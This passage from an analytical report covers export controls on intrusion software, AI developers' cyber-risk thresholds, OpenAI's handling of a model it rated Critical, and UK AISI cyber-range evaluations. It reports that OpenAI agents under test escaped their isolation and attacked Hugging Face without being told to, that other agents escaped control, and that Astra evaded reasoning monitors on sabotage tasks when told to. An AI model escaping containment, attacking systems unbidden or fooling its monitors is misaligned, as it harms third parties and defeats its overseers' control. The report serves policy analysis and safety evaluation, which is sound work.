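- The software entry exempts products that only deliver updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator.
- The entries for know-how exempt "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response".

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them so they can resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The members added that governments may still check whether exporters who rely on these exemptions comply with the controls.

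These changes did not alter the definition of intrusion software. Hinck found it unclear how the changes would help makers of legitimate security tools that serve neither exempt purpose.

### Licence exception ACE

In October 2021, almost four years after the Wassenaar changes, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule that put the 2017 text into American law and created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The law firm Wiley, in *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), quotes the department's aim of ensuring that American companies "are not fueling authoritarian practices". BIS published the final version in May 2022, after receiving 12 further comments.

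Whether ACE covers an export of intrusion tools depends mainly on who receives them. In the table, a "country of concern" is any country that the United States lists because of national security, weapons proliferation or an arms embargo.

| Recipient | Whether ACE covers the export |
|---|---|
| Anyone in the most heavily embargoed countries | No |
| A government body in a country of concern, or someone acting for it | No, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
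| A private recipient in a country listed over national security or an arms embargo | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the recipient is an American subsidiary, bank, insurer or civil health institution |
| Anyone else | Yes |

Whichever row applies, the exporter cannot use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator. Interference includes reading data as well as altering it or blocking access to it.

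The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the controls would lead to only 170 new licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. One commenter called the cost a gross underestimate because exporters would struggle to understand such a complex rule, though nobody supplied a better figure. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) also warned that ACE is "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. The two assessments are compatible, because ACE may cover most sales even though a company still has to work out whether it covers a particular one.

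One company objected that the rule on people who act for a government would discourage collaboration, because exporters would have to check foreign researchers' affiliations before talking to them. BIS acknowledged that exporters would sometimes have to check but kept the rule, because those governments could otherwise obtain the tools through individuals. The final version has a longer list of what counts as a government body. For example, a foreign airline counts if a government owns at least 25 percent of its voting shares.

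BIS also closed a gap between these controls and the encryption rules. A hacking tool that contains certain encryption functions falls under the encryption entries, which have their own licence exception. A seller could have escaped ACE's ban on unauthorised uses by adding encryption to a tool. BIS added the same ban to the encryption exception, where it applies to code-breaking products, network penetration tools and automated tools that analyse network weaknesses.

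The European Union went further towards a rule based on purpose. Its control list had included intrusion software since 2015, and its 2021 dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, also covers unlisted products specially designed for covert surveillance of people. An exporter needs a licence for such a product if its government warns that the buyer may intend it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such an intention through its own checks must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Officials can therefore stop a sale of a new kind of spyware before it is on a control list.

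### The spyware trade and the case for controls

The human-rights case for these controls starts from the harm spyware does to the people it exposes. A dissident whose messages reach the secret police may be imprisoned or tortured, and has little chance of suing a foreign supplier. The supplier's own government can intervene before the sale, but only if it has the legal power. A licence requirement gives it that power and makes the company disclose the customer.

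Security researchers replied that the controls would hamper the people who protect dissidents and everyone else. Someone has to analyse spyware, find the flaws it exploits and report them to manufacturers. A determined government could buy from a country outside the Arrangement, while a law-abiding researcher would have to wait for a licence.

Many human-rights advocates accepted the second argument about the American draft. Hinck notes that human-rights and internet-freedom groups joined industry in opposing the 2015 proposal. They still wanted to restrict spyware sales, but they disagreed with BIS about whether its wording could separate spyware from defensive tools. The fall from almost 300 comments in 2015 to 12 in 2021 suggests that the later exemptions met many of the objections. This evidence is imperfect because BIS had already adopted the interim rule when it asked for the 2021 comments.

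There is little public evidence that the controls reduced the spyware trade. Hinck wrote in 2018 that revelations of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators had continued, although the EU had listed the tools since 2015. Listing therefore did not end the trade, but the revelations do not show how many sales it prevented or whether governments had licensed the reported ones, as the Arrangement allows them to do.

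Israel illustrates how much the effect of the controls depends on national policy. It is not a Wassenaar member, but its domestic law automatically adopts the Arrangement's controls. In early 2016 it tried to define intrusion software more rigorously, and a few months later it substantially reduced the scope and strength of its licence requirements. The BIS estimate of 170 applications is not useful here either, because it is a forecast, includes other surveillance equipment and does not count refusals.

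### Three products under the current American rules

A commercial spyware console is the easiest product to classify. Its operator uses it to send commands to a hidden program on someone's phone and collect the data, so it falls under the phrase "command and control". The phone's owner has not authorised this, so ACE does not appear to cover the sale, even when the customer is a police force in an allied country. The seller needs an individual licence, as the drafters intended.

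A penetration-testing framework can do much the same thing. It delivers an exploit, takes control of the target machine and lets the tester issue commands, so the description covers it too. But the client has agreed to the attack. An American company can therefore use ACE to sell the framework to a Japanese manufacturer or a Chinese bank, but it needs a licence to sell to a Chinese ministry. If the framework contains certain encryption functions, the encryption rules apply to it instead. If its developers publish the code for anyone to download, it generally falls outside the export regulations, however effective it is.

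Suppose a researcher then finds a flaw in a foreign company's browser and sends the company a working exploit with an explanation of how it works. The 2015 draft would have treated the explanation as controlled know-how. The current rules exempt it because the company is responsible for fixing the browser. The exemption does not apply if the researcher sells the explanation to a broker who resells exploits, so the researcher would have to check whether ACE covers the sale.

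Sharing the explanation with another researcher falls between these cases, because the colleague may want to study the technique without being responsible for repairing the browser. Commenters therefore asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to widen the exemption. BIS declined, replying that many of the activities they described, such as discussing attackers' techniques or identifying vulnerable products, were outside the controls anyway. License Exception ACE would cover sharing with most private colleagues abroad, but not with one in China who had no part in fixing the flaw or responding to an incident.

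### Whether the controls reach an AI model

The list's software entry covers products "specially designed or modified" for the "generation" of intrusion software. A general-purpose AI model that writes an exploit generates such software in the ordinary sense, but it may not count as "specially designed or modified" to do so.

Under the American regulations, an item can count as specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function that the entry describes. The regulations also exclude some software developed for general purposes from this definition. The developer of a general-purpose model would have a good argument that it falls outside the entry, because the model uses largely the same skills to write an exploit as to write and debug ordinary programs. The argument would be weaker if the developer had trained the model extensively on breaking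 into computers.

The words "or modified" matter more for a specialised model such as GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's hacking model, which is a much better candidate for control than a general assistant. Writing an exploit for a flaw may count as generating intrusion software, but finding the flaw does not by itself. A program that connects a model to a target network and relays the model's commands to compromised machines would be an even stronger candidate, since it closely resembles a penetration-testing framework.

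On this reading, a specialised model could fall under the control while a more capable general model stayed outside it, because the test depends on what the developer designed the model to do rather than how well it can hack. If a developer made its general models better at everything, they could reach any level of hacking ability without meeting the description.

The entry for know-how may cover more, because it could apply to a model's answers. After the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models by letter in June 2026, several lawyers examined how export law applies to AI. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that controlled technology includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. He concludes that the definition "arguably sweeps in outputs from AI models".

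Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* takes the firmer view that the law depends on the content of information, whether a person or a model wrote it. The article reports a Law Reform Institute test in which models from four American developers each produced information that probably fell under the separate controls on arms data. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around safeguards, but they did not build anything to check the answers. The test supports the general argument about outputs but does not settle how the intrusion-software entries apply.

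If the argument is right, step-by-step instructions for developing a new exploit could be controlled know-how when a model sends them to a user abroad. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure might cover the same answer if the user maintains the flawed software. The list does not include intrusion software itself, so the finished exploit would raise a different question. A lawyer reviewing one export can apply these distinctions, but a model would have to apply them during a conversation.

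Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical of using the theory to block a whole model. The letter to Anthropic named the models but no controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Answers that a model has not yet written may also be only "potential access", which BIS has said is not a release of technology. The essay argues that Commerce probably could not have relied on an existing list entry for the models, because the entry for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) came from a rule that BIS rescinded in May 2025. That argument is about models in general and does not settle whether one modified for hacking could fall under the intrusion-software entry.

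Just Security found that BIS had given no authoritative guidance on AI outputs. For now, the best reading is that the software entry probably doesn't cover general-purpose models but may cover specialised ones, while the entry for know-how could apply to some answers from either. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would probably fall outside the controls as published software, as a freely available penetration-testing framework does.

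### How a description ages

The Wassenaar members have not had to rewrite the definition of intrusion software as hacking tools have improved. The same wording covers a console that controls ten phones and one that controls 10,000. In this respect, the wording has lasted better than the 56-bit threshold.

The threshold's main weakness was that its wording covered both attackers' and defenders' tools from the beginning. This differs from the problem in premise 1, where improvement puts nearly every system on the same side of a threshold. Officials had no level to raise, so they exempted certain purposes and users. They also narrowed the description once, with the phrase "command and control", but the narrower wording still covers both a spyware console and a penetration-testing framework, so ACE is needed to separate them.

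BIS came closest to grading the tools in 2015, when it proposed a stricter policy for those with zero-day or rootkit capabilities. That boundary would have been unstable, because a flaw stops being a zero-day when the manufacturer learns of it, and a framework that lets customers load their own exploits can support a zero-day attack without including a zero-day exploit. BIS left the policy out of the 2021 rule.

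The private recipients favoured under ACE are nearly the same as those to whom the Clinton administration gave easier access to encryption in 1998. Officials started with a number for encryption and a description for hacking software, and in both cases they ended up relying on the identity of the customer. Considering the customer is a reasonable way to account for danger, since the same tool can be used to protect a bank or spy on a journalist. But it requires the seller to know who the customer is and judge what the customer will do.

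A company that sells penetration-testing software usually has a contract and can ask what network the buyer intends to test, but an AI developer may serve millions of people who can hide their location and give a false reason for a request. Someone asking for an exploit to test a company's server may type the same words as someone planning to break into it.

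## The cyber thresholds AI developers have written for themselves

AI developers have no simple number for hacking ability either, so most state their cyber thresholds in words, as the Wassenaar members did for hacking software. The Wassenaar definition covers both crude and advanced tools, whereas developers try to describe how capable a model must be before stricter safeguards apply. OpenAI has treated models as crossing both of its cyber levels, High in February 2026 and Critical in September, so its record shows what a developer does when its own threshold applies.

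### How the thresholds compare

Jackson and colleagues collected the cyber thresholds that developers had published by January 2026, and the table below gives shortened versions. Anthropic revised its policy in February, so its row gives the earlier wording.

| Developer | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
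| OpenAI | Critical | Write working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a general goal |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | No named level | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
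| Amazon | Critical | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow |
| Microsoft | High | Help a person of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks |
| Microsoft | Critical | Help a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or enable experts to attack hardened targets in new ways |
| Magic | Critical | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold |
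| Meta | Three outcomes | Break into a well-protected corporate network unaided, exploit critical flaws before defenders can fix them, or run scams that cause widespread economic damage |

These developers define their thresholds differently. OpenAI asks mainly what a model can do alone. Amazon and Microsoft ask how much it would help a person with a stated level of skill, and Google DeepMind asks how much harm that help would add. One model could therefore cross some of these thresholds and stay below others. If a model coached a beginner through breaking into a computer system, it could reach Microsoft's Critical level but arguably not OpenAI's High level, because a person would still carry out the steps. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American policy institute, points out that nobody outside OpenAI can say whether OpenAI's Critical level corresponds to another developer's.

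Magic, a company that builds coding models, comes closest to a numerical threshold. Its policy covers a model that would give a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing power, a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Testers would need to estimate what the same attack would cost without the model.

Some developers recognised cyber risk without setting a threshold. In January 2026, xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy" to prevent cyber misuse and had thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though it planned to add others. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had not specified a cyber threshold. A model from one of these companies could become much better at hacking without triggering a response the company had written down in advance.

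All these frameworks began as voluntary policies. Developers use the levels to decide when to escalate a case, limit deployment or add safeguards. At OpenAI, the chief executive or an appointee of the chief executive makes the final decision. The company's leaders also appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and can act without the group's participation. A board committee may review the leaders' decisions, and the board may reverse them. In 2025, ailabwatch doubted that the group or the board would successfully oppose something the leadership wanted.

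### OpenAI's wording, clause by clause

A model reaches one of OpenAI's levels if it meets either of that level's two conditions. The table separates what testers could establish from what they would still have to judge.

| Phrase | Level | What a test could show | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "automating end-to-end cyber operations" | High | Whether the model completes an attack with nobody helping | How often it has to succeed |
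| "reasonably hardened targets" | High | Which protections the target has | How much protection is reasonable |
| "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | High | Whether the flaw is real and the exploit works | Whether an attacker would have a use for it |
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Critical | Whether the exploit works on a flaw the maker did not know about | Very little |
| "of all severity levels" | Critical | How severe the maker considers each flaw | Whether finding only the worst flaws would be enough |
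| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Critical | Which systems the model broke into | How many are "many", and which systems are critical |
| "without human intervention" | Critical | What people did during the test | Whether choosing a target or restarting a stalled attempt counts |
| "novel strategies" | Critical | What the model did at each step | How far an attack must differ from known ones |

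The testable phrases mostly describe the kind of task, while the phrases that set its difficulty require judgement. So two evaluators could agree on everything a model did in a test and still disagree about whether it had reached the Critical threshold.

OpenAI faced this problem with Astra. *Path to Astra* reports that the model broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI concluded from the evidence as a whole that Astra met the threshold. This was the more cautious decision, since a strict reader might not call these "many" critical systems.

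Another difficulty is that the High level refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" without giving a date for "existing". OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and the speeding up of AI research against researchers' productivity in 2024. Without a similar date for cyber, someone could argue that a new model removes no bottleneck because an earlier model already removed it. On that reading, the threshold would rise with every release. OpenAI has not applied it that way, since it has assessed successive models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

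In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* also described High differently from the framework. Under that description, a model counts as High if it can write exploits that work remotely on unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or if it can give meaningful help with sophisticated intrusions that are hard to detect. The assistance criterion is easier to meet than the framework's examples, which involve automation. It covers a case ailabwatch had warned about, that a model might greatly strengthen human attackers before it could automate their work. The exploit criterion, however, brings High closer to Critical. The remaining differences are that a Critical model must succeed against many critical systems, across all severity levels and without human help.

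OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has three cyber tiers. Tier 2 largely repeats the High threshold from the Preparedness Framework and adds that the model gives substantial help to small organisations. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. But the two documents define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework sets it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

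If OpenAI had derived each capability threshold from the harm it was willing to risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, a limit at least a hundred times lower in dollars would normally produce a lower threshold. The identical wording suggests that OpenAI reused its existing levels, so they provide little information about how much risk it accepts. The levels could still be appropriate, since a model that meets the Critical description could plausibly cause either amount of damage.

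### The versions of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023, when its models were far from these levels. The company called the framework "a living document" and kept that description in the April 2025 version. In 2025 it also removed the low and medium levels, which had been below High and Critical, because they had played no part in its decisions.

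The 2025 version keeps two levels. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also introduces Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Safeguards Reports, which explain how the company will protect against the resulting risk. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both.

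Some of the changes tightened the framework. The 2023 version had one sentence on the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions. The 2025 version requires safeguards against this when a model rated High in cyber is used internally on a large scale. OpenAI also stopped evaluating safeguards by rerunning its capability tests with them in place. ailabwatch called that method inadequate because a model that refuses a plain request may still comply with a cleverly worded one.

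Other changes loosened OpenAI's framework. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, a commitment that ailabwatch says it ignored. Under the 2025 version, outsiders evaluate a model if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it. OpenAI also removed persuasion, along with its thresholds, from the risks it tracks. It argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and needed a society-wide response. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this argument unconvincing and wanted OpenAI to at least keep studying the risk under the framework.

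The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has an appendix listing required security practices and examples of acceptable safeguards for High, but its only instruction for Critical was to halt development until a standard existed. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

### From High to Critical in seven months

In December 2025, before any of its models had reached High in cyber, OpenAI began planning as though each new one could. It had taken a similar approach in biology, warning in June 2025 that its models were approaching High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in July the company released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High.

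GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber. As the framework required, OpenAI deployed safeguards against misuse, including training its models to refuse harmful requests, automatic classifiers that detect such requests, and later checks for abusive accounts. The company reports that it strengthened these safeguards with each launch. It is hard to judge whether they were strong enough, because the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. ailabwatch objected that this phrase could describe the right standard for any dangerous capability, so it doesn't specify what High in particular requires.

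In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents were taking part in an internal cyber evaluation with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Astra was not involved.

The incident exposed a weakness in the framework's requirements for High models. OpenAI's rules on misuse applied to external release and its rules on misaligned behaviour applied to large-scale internal deployment, but the harm came from a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored every training run or other use of a model with tools, and had concentrated on the activities it considered most dangerous.

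On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, about seven months after it first treated a model as High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September.

### What Critical required and what OpenAI did

The framework's requirements for Critical can be compared with OpenAI's own account of August and September.

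| What the 2025 framework set out | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls and continued other work |
| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Added isolation, network restrictions, encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation) | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, then rated Astra under the existing version |
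| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Concluded on 1 September that they were sufficient and restricted the strongest cyber functions |

OpenAI estimated that its safety monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activities. Automatic detectors inspected every piece of text the model produced and passed suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If those systems found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 18 August, OpenAI still had a significant number of research tasks to move into more secure environments.

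OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Fortune linked the pause to Astra's Critical rating because OpenAI had promised in the framework to pause at that level.

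The dates suggest a weaker connection. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it had probably begun by 4 August, before the company announced its concern about Astra. In September, OpenAI said that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to make the training systems more secure. However, it also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The incident and Astra's test results both contributed to the slowdown. The limits on Astra work from 7 August and the monitoring of every use of Astra with tools can be traced more directly to the threshold.

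Whether OpenAI complied with its requirement to halt development depends on how strictly the requirement is read. On a strict reading, the company should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written a general standard for Critical models. Instead, it continued some training and evaluation under tighter controls. By the release, it had publicly described Astra's safeguards but had not issued anything for Critical comparable to the appendix for High.

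On a reading more favourable to OpenAI, which relies on the word "until", a complete halt was never necessary. The company announced stricter controls on the same day as its first warning, and it could regard them as the specification that the framework demanded. It also formally concluded that Astra was Critical only on 1 September, after putting many of the safeguards in place.

The requirement is flawed because its text supports both readings. A halt that ends when the developer specifies its own safeguards can last a day or a year, depending on how quickly the developer writes them and how demanding they are. The framework created pressure to improve security, but employees and outsiders couldn't learn from it in advance how much improvement would be enough.

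OpenAI's evidence that the final safeguards were sufficient is also mixed. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests Astra didn't refuse still had to get past other layers of protection. But OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors check for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks. OpenAI did not find it more likely to break security rules under normal conditions. Even so, monitoring written reasoning, a safeguard OpenAI relied on, had become less dependable in the first model to need Critical protection.

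OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced cyber functions from ordinary customers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that these customers could use the model for defensive tasks such as secure code review, but OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits. A small group of testers received broader access, with approved defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also prevent some legitimate security work. The framework had already listed access for trusted users as a possible safeguard at High.

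The third test of a meaningful threshold is therefore only partly met. Crossing the Critical threshold led to stronger safeguards and a restricted release, as the framework required. But OpenAI decided what those safeguards would be during the crossing, and its broadest pause was at least partly a response to an incident. The High threshold did better on this test because the framework described its safeguards, though vaguely, before a model reached that level.

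### Revision and the charge of convenience

Critics argue that developers change commitments that become inconvenient. ailabwatch wrote in 2025 that OpenAI "historically abandons its promises whenever convenient", and Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause training. OpenAI's latest revision raises the same suspicion because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it began as models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels.

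Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind the framework. OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI's main defence is that it cannot write good rules for abilities it has not yet seen. It argues that policy should develop "openly and repeatedly", with stronger rules as capabilities grow. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument, because a company that had followed the 2025 framework exactly could still have failed to monitor dangerous tests adequately. OpenAI now wants a framework that connects its safeguards across training and deployment.

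The record supports the critics less on cyber than on audits and persuasion. OpenAI applied the existing wording of its Critical level to Astra, its most important model, accepted delays and then introduced controls that went beyond the framework. It did not raise the level to keep Astra below it. In November, The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian news report, still described the Critical level in essentially the same terms as in 2025.

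The critics have a stronger case about the order of events. OpenAI had expected to finish its rules for Critical before it had a Critical model. If it had, outsiders could have compared its conduct with a standard written when no release was pending. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI had not published the new Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises safeguards by stage, from research to internal use and public release. It is not a new version of the framework, so it leaves open whether OpenAI will change the High and Critical cyber levels.

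OpenAI's current framework has no level above Critical, and the company's next pause was a response to its models' behavior. According to The Insider, OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models in late September, after several incidents with agents that had escaped its control. It resumed in October with stronger protections and no internet access for the models.

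## How AI cyber capability is tested, and what happens when tests become too easy

A threshold that describes what a model can do is only as good as the tests for it, so OpenAI based its rating of Astra on automated benchmarks, some public and some private, and assessments by security experts. Most published results come from three kinds of test: capture-the-flag puzzles, time horizons and cyber ranges. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses all three and studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years.

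| Test | What the score measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | How many short, self-contained tasks the model solves | Joining many steps into one attack |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in expert time, that the model completes at a set reliability | Tasks unlike those in the collection, or longer than its longest |
| Cyber range | How often the model completes an attack on a simulated network, or how far it gets | People who notice the attack and respond |

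### Capture-the-flag puzzles

A puzzle is easy to score because the model either returns the hidden text or it doesn't. Testers usually run each puzzle several times and report the average. Scores on OpenAI's puzzles rose from 27 to 76 percent in 2025. That left only 24 points before the maximum, so the same puzzles could not measure another rise of that size.

AISI sorts its puzzles by the skill a person would need to solve them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could solve an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time.

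Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time and can't retry would finish a 32-step attack in about 19 percent of its attempts (0.95³²). So a model could score very well on puzzles and still be poor at whole attacks, which OpenAI's High and Critical levels mostly describe.

### Time horizons

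A time horizon summarizes a model's scores on many tasks as one length of time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI labels each task with the time a human expert would need, runs the model on all of them, and estimates how long a task can get before the model's success rate drops below 80 percent. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, was 16 minutes. This figure applies only to tasks similar to AISI's, which are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses.

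In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means almost threefold growth a year. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust. Leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software work in general, imply 4.2 months.

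The lengths themselves are less certain. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. Even under that limit, Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. When a model never fails the longest tasks, testers can't see where its reliability begins to fall, so they know its horizon is long but can't tell whether it is 12 hours or 50.

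### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can safely try attacks. AISI has experts build each of its ranges as a chain of weaknesses. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through the chain, which tests planning and persistence in a way that puzzles mostly don't.

"The Last Ones" simulates a small company's network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps had let AISI rank models even when none could finish.

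In the same tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models.

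Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and neither penalised models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next ranges were harder. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a route to the target. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim is to test whether a model can find a way through a network whose security design has been reviewed by specialists.

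Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automatic protection on individual machines. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review it. A model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it to gain administrator control of the research section and gave it no hints.

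| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports these counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in several headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

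The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to check them, and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. This behaviour resembles OpenAI's second condition for Critical, which concerns novel attacks. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, says the behaviour supports OpenAI's judgement that both models are Critical.

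But the test was easier than a real attack on a well-defended company in several ways:

- An error in the router settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines in front of them.
- Nobody watched the network or responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked the most recent security updates.
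- The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This makes sense as a description of the models, since larger budgets, better tools or a human guide could all improve their results. But it would be wrong about attacks on real companies, where defenders might stop a model that succeeds every time in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying the results do not show that a model could evade "a capable security operations team". He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

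### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts at a range give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success and no attempt affects another. The probability of exactly k successes in 10 is then:

P(k) = C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. For 3 successes, the bottom of an exact 95 percent confidence interval is the value of p at which 3 or more successes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. That value is 0.067. The top is the value at which 3 or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, which is 0.652. The same method gives the other rows below.

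| Result | Observed rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74–100% |

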